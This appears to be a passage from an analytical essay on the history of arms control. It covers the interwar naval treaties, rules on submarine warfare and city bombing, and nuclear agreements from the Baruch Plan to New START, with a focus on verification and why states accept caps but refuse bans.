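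The other reading is that the ban held for nearly everyone. The treaty still had 162 members in November 2026, counting Ukraine. Lebanon joined in 2026, in the middle of a crisis (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Thailand and Cambodia, both members, fought each other in July 2025, and neither left the treaty. When Thai soldiers stepped on mines that appeared to be freshly laid, Thailand demanded an explanation through the treaty's procedure. Cambodia said the mines were old and did not claim a right to lay new ones.

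Most members do not expect to be invaded by a much stronger neighbour, so their membership and compliance are weak evidence of what they would do if they expected an invasion. Norway is better evidence. It borders Russia and belongs to NATO, like the five states that left, yet it has stayed in both treaties. But it also hosted the negotiations on mines and led those on cluster munitions, so leaving would have been unusually embarrassing for it.

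The first reading therefore seems closer to the truth for states that feel directly threatened, and the second for everyone else. Project Ploughshares suggests that negotiating a humanitarian ban can itself make a weapon seem less valuable, and to some extent this happened. Kalniņš said Latvia had deliberately been developing alternatives to mines. Latvia still left the treaty, even though those alternatives let its army do without mines.

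## Battleships, submarines and bombers between the world wars

In 1921 navies measured their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning new ones. The Washington Naval Treaty, which they signed with France and Italy in February 1922, stopped most of this building and capped the tonnage of capital ships each country could keep. The caps lasted until the end of 1936. Between the wars, governments also tried to write rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, but they stopped following them within about a year of the start of the Second World War.

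### The terms

On 12 November 1921, the first day of the Washington conference, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the other delegates by naming the ships he wanted them to scrap. He proposed that the three largest navies scrap 66 capital ships, totalling 1,878,043 tons, according to the Associated Press's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921). Many of these ships were old or unfinished.

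Harding and Hughes (1921) argued in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* that one country's building programme always leads to another's, so the powers had to end the competition instead of regulating it. Hughes offered to scrap 15 American ships still under construction, which had already cost more than $330 million. He based each navy's share on its existing strength, because a country that tried to improve its position would give the others a reason to do the same.

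The delegates changed some details. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship Mutsu, so the United States finished two more of its own and Britain got permission to build two, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains. In the end, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

| Type of ship | Limit on each ship | United States and Britain, each | Japan | France and Italy, each |
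|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 525,000 tons in total | 315,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons (two could reach 33,000), 8-inch guns | 135,000 tons in total | 81,000 | 60,000 |
| Other warships, such as cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | No total | No total | No total |

Some existing ships were over the size limit, including the 41,200-ton Hood, which Britain kept. With a few exceptions, the five countries could not start a new capital ship for ten years, and after that only to replace one that was about 20 years old. Navies had six months to make most of the condemned ships unfit for war, and another year to finish disposing of them, usually by sinking them or breaking them up. From the end of 1936, any one country could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the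 Limitation of Armament* (1922) prints the full rules.

### Why three rivals preferred a cap

Britain had the largest fleet, but many of its ships were becoming obsolete. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, argues that Britain could only have come third if the naval race had continued. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, hated giving up first place. But the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, Britain owed the United States money from the war, and newspapers that normally supported the navy were demanding cuts. The treaty let Britain have equality with the United States without having to build for it. It also did not limit the number of cruisers, and Britain needed many of them to protect its trade routes.

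Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, reaching almost a third of government spending. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had championed the new ships, but he knew Japan could not afford to keep racing the United States. He also saw that a treaty would reduce the American fleet and the threat it posed to Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

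The United States could best afford a naval race, but Congress did not want to pay for one. It voted overwhelmingly to ask President Warren Harding to hold talks with Britain and Japan. Harding had wanted a big navy, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, expected the other powers to refuse the offer and take the blame. The historian John Maurer writes in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Britain and Japan feared what would happen if the talks failed. A month before the talks began, Harding had told a friendly journalist that the United States would race in earnest if the others would not agree.

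All three governments could predict roughly how the race would go, because battleships took years to build, their cost was known, and legislatures voted much of the money in public. Everyone would probably spend a great deal, and the United States would come out ahead. The treaty let them settle for something close to their existing positions and save the money.

The hardest question was Japan's share. Japanese naval planners thought they needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners made much the same calculation, so they insisted on 60 per cent. Katō accepted 60 per cent on condition that the United States and Britain built no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. Without a major base in Guam or the Philippines, the American fleet would have trouble fighting near Japan early in a war. Hughes agreed because he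 did not expect Congress to pay for such bases. Britain could still fortify Singapore, which lies just west of the area the rule covered.

Some politicians already doubted the value of battleships, which made the treaty easier to accept. Lloyd George thought they were obsolete, and the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe called them "probably useless". Most admirals disagreed. The head of the British navy, David Beatty, had threatened to resign rather than surrender supremacy at sea. The treaty let all the rival navies keep large battle fleets, so states could sign it without deciding who was right.

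There were also very few parties, because the war had removed Germany as a naval rival and Russia was recovering from civil war. Stigma played almost no part, because nobody thought battleships were crueller than cruisers.

### A limit that others could check

Tonnage is a matter of degree, and Schelling warned that limits of degree are hard to agree on without talking, but the delegates in Washington had three months to talk. They defined a ton as 2,240 pounds and a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight when ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and food but without fuel. Because fuel didn't count, a navy with long distances to cover could carry more of it without using up its tonnage allowance.

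The treaty had no inspectors. Countries had to tell each other when they started and finished a replacement ship, and give its tonnage and main dimensions. The others had to trust those figures or check them with their own sources. Coe and Vaynman show that governments thought this was good enough. Shipyards mostly built capital ships in the open, and each one took years, so spies and newspapers would report a forbidden ship long before it could fight. A French delegate said it was difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspections were unnecessary for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. It admitted that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but thought they would spot a large one.

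Japan later showed that the Admiralty was too confident about guns. In 1937, after the treaty had expired, Japan began building the Yamato-class battleships, the most powerful in the world, in great secrecy to hide their guns and armour from American and British intelligence. The ships broke no treaty in force, but they suggest that a closed country could have hidden more than the Admiralty assumed, even if it could not hide a whole battleship.

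### Armies and air forces

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. A country with conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, which is why Hughes's proposal left out naval aircraft.

Inspections could have made up for this. The Allies had inspected Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, which limited the German army and banned a German air force. Britain and France believed these inspections had worked, but they probably overrated them. From 1925 Germany secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go.

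France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement because it wanted proof that Germany was still weaker. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would see how badly prepared it was. The Admiralty reported in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing it once it learned how little Britain had. The United States similarly worried that Japan would discover the state of American defences in the Philippines.

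Coe and Vaynman read these failures as evidence for their theory that states refuse inspections that expose too much. The British documents support this well, since officials gave exactly this reason in private. But the theory does not fully explain why the talks on land and air forces failed. France wanted Germany to remain weaker and Germany wanted equality, so they would have disagreed about the limits even with a perfect inspection system. Germany walked out of the disarmament conference in Geneva in October 1933, after Hitler came to power.

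### Cruisers, carriers and cheating

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, with Japan at 60 per cent of both. The final treaty dropped these totals and limited only the size of each ship. Navies responded by building cruisers close to the maximum of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Japanese admirals saw these heavy cruisers as near-capital ships that could make up for Japan having fewer battleships.

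An attempt to cap cruisers failed at Geneva in 1927. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, traces how rivalry between Britain and the United States, and later the threats from Japan and Germany, made it hard to extend the limits. Britain wanted many small cruisers to patrol its empire, while the United States wanted big ones to escort its battle fleet. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 gave each of them more of the kind it preferred. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists the totals:

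| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (tons) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

The London treaty allowed Japan 70 per cent of the American total in light cruisers but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which its navy cared about most. It also capped destroyers and submarines and extended the pause on replacing capital ships through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). France and Italy did not accept the new totals.

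The Washington treaty also encouraged navies to convert capital ships into aircraft carriers, the U.S. Navy's historians note, because each country could convert two that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Hughes's list of ships to scrap had included the unfinished Japanese ships Akagi and Kaga. Japan turned both into carriers, and in December 1941 their aircraft helped attack the American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

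Some navies cheated on the tonnage of individual ships. *Naval Gazing* calls Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst case. Japan built them with smaller guns so that they counted as light cruisers, then gave them heavy-cruiser guns after the treaties had lapsed. The Admiralty had expected roughly this kind of cheating, since spies were more likely to miss extra weight than an extra ship.

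The system ended because Japan left openly and legally, not because of cheating, so better inspections would not have helped. Japanese naval leaders who had always resented the 60 per cent ratio gained influence in the 1930s, and Japan gave the required two years' notice in 1934. Its delegates walked out of another conference in London on 15 January 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The following month, rebellious soldiers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, who had supported the Washington treaty as prime minister and was still resisting higher military spending.

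Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and reduced the limit for cruisers to 8,000 tons. But the treaty let them exceed these limits if a country outside it did so, and Naval Gazing (2019) notes that a signatory could in theory abandon the whole treaty if it thought its security required doing so.

### Whether the treaty restrained the race

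The United States completed no battleships between 1923 and 1941, and Japan completed none between 1921 and 1941. Arms Control Wonk calls this pause "a fiction" because the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, but that goes too far. A heavy cruiser was less than a third of the size of the largest battleship the treaty allowed, so the new race was probably much cheaper than a battleship race would have been. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, although other kinds of arming continued.

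The treaty probably did not cause all of the savings. Congress was already turning against the American programme, and Britain and Japan were in deep recessions, so some of the ships that the three countries gave up might never have been completed. But without an agreement, each government would have found it harder to cancel ships while its rivals kept building.

The treaty therefore restrained battleship building and redirected part of the competition. This mattered because aircraft later replaced the battleship's guns as the main weapon of naval war. It's hard to say how much the treaty sped up that change. Navies were already interested in carriers, and the treaty capped carriers too, but it also left navies with large hulls they could use only for carriers.

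Critics have complained that the treaties held back Britain and the United States while their future enemies cheated. *Naval Gazing* calls this unfair. The original arms race suggests why, since the treaty stopped Japan's ambitious building programme of 1921 as well as the American one.

### Submarines

Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines in Washington. The ban would have been clear, and compliance could probably have been checked, since the Admiralty expected to hear of any new submarine before long, just as it would of a battleship. France and other countries refused, arguing that the problem was how navies used submarines. Submarines were useful to countries that could not afford a large battle fleet, so weaker navies had more to lose from a ban than Britain did.

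The powers instead repeated the old rule that a submarine had to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. They put it in a 1922 treaty that never took effect, in the London treaty of 1930 and in a separate protocol in 1936.

The First World War had already shown that this rule was hard for submarines to follow. As Scharre and Lamberth recount, Britain began arming merchant ships in 1913 and assured the United States that they would never fire first. But it told their captains to fire on any submarine clearly chasing them with hostile intent, and it later instructed merchant ships to ram surfaced submarines. A submarine that gave a warning therefore risked being sunk, and it had no room for a merchant crew anyway. The United States proposed in 1915 that submarines should stop merchant ships only to search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. After that Germany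 alternated between restraint and attacks without warning, including the sinking of the liner Lusitania, which killed more than 1,000 people. In January 1917 Germany abandoned the rule altogether, and the United States declared war in April.

In September 1939 Hitler again ordered his submarines to follow the rule. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and now even an unarmed ship could radio a submarine's position to British warships. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several types of merchant ship. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, although Germany's use of it had helped bring the United States into the First World War.

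Scharre and Lamberth suggest that navies could have agreed to use submarines only against warships, which would have been a simpler rule that submarines could obey. But Germany's best hope of defeating Britain at sea was to cut off British imports, so Germany would have had to give up most of its submarines' value.

### Bombing cities

Since governments could not agree to limit bombers, they tried to limit what bombers could attack. Lawyers drafted rules at The Hague in 1923 that prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. The rules also prohibited bombing a military target if this would indiscriminately hit civilians, except near the front line, where aircraft could attack if the target was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Governments never adopted the draft, and it is hard to see how a bomber crew could have applied it at night.

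In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians. When war began the next year, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the countries involved not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw and argued that this was legal because the city was defended. Poland could barely retaliate and managed only one air attack on Germany.

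Britain and Germany were more careful with each other at first. Hitler told his air force to attack only military targets in Britain and reserved for himself any decision to bomb civilians in retaliation. Britain attacked German ships but mostly held back from bombing targets on land. In May 1940 a German attack on Rotterdam killed about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then began a much wider campaign against German oil plants, railways and factories. Most of these were in or near cities, and British bombers often missed. On 24 August several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and both sides were soon attacking civilians on purpose.

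Scharre and Lamberth attribute the bombing of civilians to accidents, miscalculation and anger rather than to a sudden decision that it would be advantageous. They also think the rule was too complicated, since it allowed bombing in some places and not in others. The accidental release of gas at Anzio supports their view, because it did not lead to escalation. In August 1940, by contrast, both air forces were already dropping bombs near cities, so a bomb in central London could easily look like deliberate escalation.

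This explanation probably gives too little weight to what the British air force wanted. Its chief after the First World War, Hugh Trenchard, had claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times greater than the physical damage, and the force had prepared for years to attack cities. These beliefs and preparations fit Legro's argument about military culture better than an unlucky accident does. Trenchard was wrong about morale, which did not collapse in either country, but his belief made city bombing seem valuable before anyone had tested it on a large scale.

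Bombing was also harder for leaders to control than gas. They could keep gas in storage until they ordered its use, but they were sending bombers out regularly, and with the equipment of 1940 they could not ensure that a crew aiming at a factory would miss the houses around it.

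## Nuclear weapons

In August 1945 one American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with a single bomb, and three days later another did the same to much of Nagasaki. Conventional raids on that scale had needed hundreds of bombers. States have since tried almost every kind of limit on nuclear weapons. In 1946 they discussed a ban for all countries but failed to agree. In 1968 they agreed on a ban for most countries, and from 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their own arsenals. The last of those caps expired in February 2026.

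### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons. Only the United States had any, and in mid-1946 it had only about nine.

An American committee did the preparatory work. Its leaders were Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company. Its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs. The committee reported in March that inspections alone would not keep countries to a promise not to build bombs, because inspectors would have to follow every stage of civilian nuclear work in plants run by governments that might want to deceive them. It proposed that an international authority control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any government caught running such a plant would then be in breach, whatever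 it claimed the plant was for. The authority would share the civilian benefits among countries.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept most of the committee's scheme but added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty.

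| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What states give up | Atomic bombs, and any dangerous nuclear plant outside the authority's control | Making, storing and using atomic weapons |
| When the United States destroys its bombs | Last, once the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| How others check | The authority runs the plants and searches for secret ones | Governments punish their own violators; a committee discusses international checks later |
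| Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Stays |

The order of the steps mattered as much as the steps themselves, and each government proposed an order in which the other took the risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium and look for hidden plants while the United States still had its bombs. American officers planning for a possible air war were relying on captured German photographs of Soviet cities, so they would have learned a lot from a survey. If the plan had then collapsed halfway, the United States would have still had its bombs and known where to find more Soviet targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs first, with no way to learn whether Soviet factories were making new ones.

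The Soviet government acknowledged the transparency–security trade-off in a 1959 disarmament proposal, which Coe and Vaynman quote. The proposal would have increased inspection in step with disarmament, but it failed too.

The two sides also disagreed over Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment. Acheson thought the demand was pointless because a UN vote could not force a great power to accept punishment without a war. The Soviet government could expect to lose most votes in the Security Council, so it saw the demand as advance permission for a war against it. Soviet negotiators made small concessions. They accepted late in 1946 that the veto would not apply to inspectors' daily work, and in 1947 they offered periodic inspections of plants that governments would continue to own. The United States replied that this would not reveal secret plants. The commission had approved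 Baruch's approach on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Settling these disputes would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and spies had already given his scientists a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. He could expect his own bomb within a few years if he refused the plan, whereas accepting it would stop his scientists' work while the Americans kept the experience of having built one. Soviet scientists started their first reactor five days before the vote in New York and tested a bomb in August 1949. The American government was just as reluctant to take a risk. President Harry Truman told Baruch that the United States should not give up the weapon until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it, and American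 forces exploded two more bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations.

Some of the usual conditions for a ban were better in 1946 than at any time since. Only one state had the weapon, very few others could hope to build it soon, the proposed limit was clear, and the public was frightened. The ban still failed because the weapon was too valuable to forgo and the Soviet Union could not tolerate the checks that a ban needed.

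### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1964, Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that between 15 and 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Despite their rivalry, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons to spread that far, and the Soviet Union especially feared a West German bomb.

The treaty they drafted recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire the weapons and agree to inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member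 can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain, but most countries gave up little by accepting it. They had no weapons programme and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not start one. Several countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, already had American protection. The treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

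The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance mainly by bookkeeping. Each state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the operators' records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it tries to detect the loss of that much before anyone could make it into a weapon.

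Inspections work much better for declared material than for secret programmes. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s, and inspectors visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists there were working on a bomb. After the Gulf War the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples. Most treaty members have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

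India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match the evidence, but other governments could not agree on a response that would stop the programme and whose consequences they would accept. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better verification alone would not have solved the problem, because the inspectors had already detected the discrepancy.

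Some states have given up the nuclear weapons on their territory. South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia and joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but it is hard to say how much of the difference the treaty explains, because the states most willing to join were often those least interested in a bomb. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this statistically and still found that states which ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their finding is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members, but no statistical correction can fully establish what a government would have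 done without the treaty.

South Korea and Taiwan had both ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1975, yet both kept working towards a bomb. They stopped mainly because the United States, which protected them, threatened to withdraw its support. The treaty contributed by giving the Americans a rule to cite and inspectors who could help check that the work had stopped. It probably mattered most in undecided countries, where a promise already made was one more reason not to start.

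### A ban without the states that have the weapons

Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons were frustrated because they thought they had kept their half of the bargain, while the five nuclear powers had not kept their promise to negotiate. In July 2017, 122 states adopted a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which allows no state an exception. Its supporters followed the landmine campaign in going ahead without the powerful states. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

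The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans developing, testing, making, possessing and stockpiling nuclear weapons (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). It also bans threatening to use them and letting another country station them on one's territory. By September 2025, 99 states, a majority of the world's countries, had signed or joined the treaty, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) gives a total of 101.

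None of the nine nuclear-armed states and no member of NATO has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Nearly all the states that joined had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the new treaty required little more of them. Critics argue that it divides governments and could weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. I know of no state that has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty for this reason, and the obligations of the two treaties are compatible.

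The prohibition treaty also postpones the hardest part, which is negotiating and verifying disarmament. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the treaty's members are to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the end of a nuclear programme. Gromyko's plan similarly put the ban first and inspectors later. The delay matters little while no nuclear-armed state wants to join, but any that did would have to settle the questions over which the Baruch Plan failed.

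Supporters of the nuclear prohibition treaty hope that stigma will eventually persuade governments to give up weapons they still see military reasons to keep. The landmine ban influenced governments outside it for a while. But generals doubted that they needed mines, whereas nuclear-armed governments treat their weapons as the final guarantee against invasion. So far the treaty has had no visible effect on the size of their arsenals.

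### Counting launchers from space

The United States and the Soviet Union made more progress on arms control by seeking narrower limits. In January 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, but the talks failed. In May 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which included a fairly similar limit on missiles. Coe and Vaynman compare these cases to find out what had changed.

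The American freeze proposal called for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials did not want them either, because they privately worried that Soviet inspectors would learn about American warheads and the devices that helped those warheads get past defences. But they thought they could not verify a freeze without inspectors, so no version of the deal was acceptable. Coe and Vaynman add that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would never have allowed at home, because it expected a refusal and wanted the moral credit.

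By 1972 the United States was willing to rely on satellites to verify an arms treaty. Satellites could not reliably count missiles, which an army can store indoors, but they could count launch silos, which are large and take a long time to dig. The negotiators therefore limited silos and the launch tubes on submarines instead of the missiles themselves.

The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests had followed the same logic. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from outside. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

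SALT I protected this kind of monitoring. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, and not to deliberately hide its forces from them. A joint commission dealt with complaints. For example, the Soviet Union objected to shelters that American crews had put over silos during construction, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

Satellites are only part of the explanation. American spy satellites were already photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, though after 1964 they showed more and officials trusted them more. The balance of forces had also changed. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. Under SALT I it could keep 1,618 launchers for long-range land-based missiles, against 1,054 for the United States, which had more bombers and better technology. The Soviet Union might therefore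 have refused a freeze in 1964 even if satellites could have verified it perfectly.

### Missile defences and multiple warheads

The other half of SALT I was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 the two countries reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

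The 1960s case for limiting missile defences rested on the fear of a first strike. If one country destroyed most of its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, even a mediocre defence might stop the few that were left. The enemy would have to build more missiles to be sure of retaliating, and the first country would then want more interceptors. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, found the idea of limiting defences odd, and told the Americans in 1967 that defensive weapons were moral, unlike offensive ones.

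Many experts also doubted that the defences would work. An attacker could overwhelm them with extra warheads and decoys, which cost less than interceptors. In 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system. Each government could therefore give up a defence it did not fully trust to get limits on an enemy system it could not safely ignore. The United States finished its one permitted site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months, while the Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow.

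Satellites could spot large installations, as the largest known violation of the treaty shows. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites, but in 1989 admitted that it broke the treaty and agreed to take down the radar, which had never come into operation.

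SALT I did not limit the most important new offensive technology, multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several places. The United States began deploying them in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile.

Both sides had proposed banning MIRVs in 1970, each on terms that suited itself. The United States wanted to ban testing and deployment, with inspections that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up with American technology. Verification was difficult, but the two sides could have monitored a ban on tests from a distance, and an untested weapon would have been much less useful. The American lead was probably the greater obstacle, because the US armed forces wanted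 to keep it and valued MIRVs as a way through Soviet defences.

The number of American warheads on long-range missiles and bombers more than doubled in the 1970s, and the Soviet number grew even faster. The cap on launchers held, but it gave both sides more reason to put extra warheads on each launcher, much as the Washington treaty had shifted naval competition to cruisers. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the talks, later said he wished he had thought harder about a world with multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs).

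### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the missiles that worried Europeans in the 1980s. The Soviet SS-20 could reach most European capitals, and the American Pershing II could reach targets in the Soviet Union within minutes. Both travelled on vehicles that could move at night, so a treaty on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) would need inspectors.

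In the first round of talks, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time of any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to study its other weapons. American officials then began to worry that Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. Critics in Washington called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

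Verification was especially hard at one factory, where the Soviet Union built both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, and opening every container to tell them apart would have shown the Americans too much about the SS-25. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, through the closed container. Inspectors could tell which missile was leaving and learn little else. Soviet officials remained nervous, and later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

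The Soviet leaders had also reconsidered how much they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. Mikhail Gorbachev and his civilian colleagues overruled him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the civilian leaders now thought inspections would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power. By 1987 the Soviet Union was sometimes proposing more intrusive inspections than the United States would accept.

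These details strongly support the idea that the transparency–security trade-off can block a treaty and that technology can ease it. But the first round of talks had other problems. The United States was asking the Soviet Union to scrap missiles already in service in return for not deploying American missiles that had yet to arrive in Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first ones arrived in November 1983. By 1987 both sides had missiles to give up, and Gorbachev wanted to end an expensive confrontation.

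The final treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. An earlier version would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe. Dropping this allowance made checking easier, because any such missile that inspectors or satellites found would be a violation. This qualifies Coe and Vaynman's point that a cap can need less monitoring than a ban.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 1991. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had many missiles of the kind it banned.

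### New START

The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Treaties helped, but so did the end of the Cold War, which left both sides with far more warheads than they wanted. The United States and Russia signed the last of these treaties, New START, in 2010.

New START limited each country to:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles, plus one for each nuclear bomber;
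- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not.

The last limit made it harder for either side to keep spare launchers ready for a sudden expansion. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found nothing to count.

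By this time the two sides could check the number of warheads on each missile, which SALT I had not covered. Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. Every missile also had its own identifying number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk.

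The limits were easy to accept because neither side needed more weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says each country could already threaten the other with the weapons it had. Aleshin calls the ceilings a comfortable level and notes that both countries had already been cutting faster than earlier treaties required. A first nuclear weapon may transform a country's security, but its 1,551st adds very little. This is probably the main reason nuclear powers have accepted caps and refused bans.

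To Vima's *New START Nuclear Treaty Set to Expire Raising Global Concerns* reports that inspections stopped during the pandemic. They never resumed, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. Both sides then stopped sharing data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials, working without inspectors, still saw no large Russian build-up, though they thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024.

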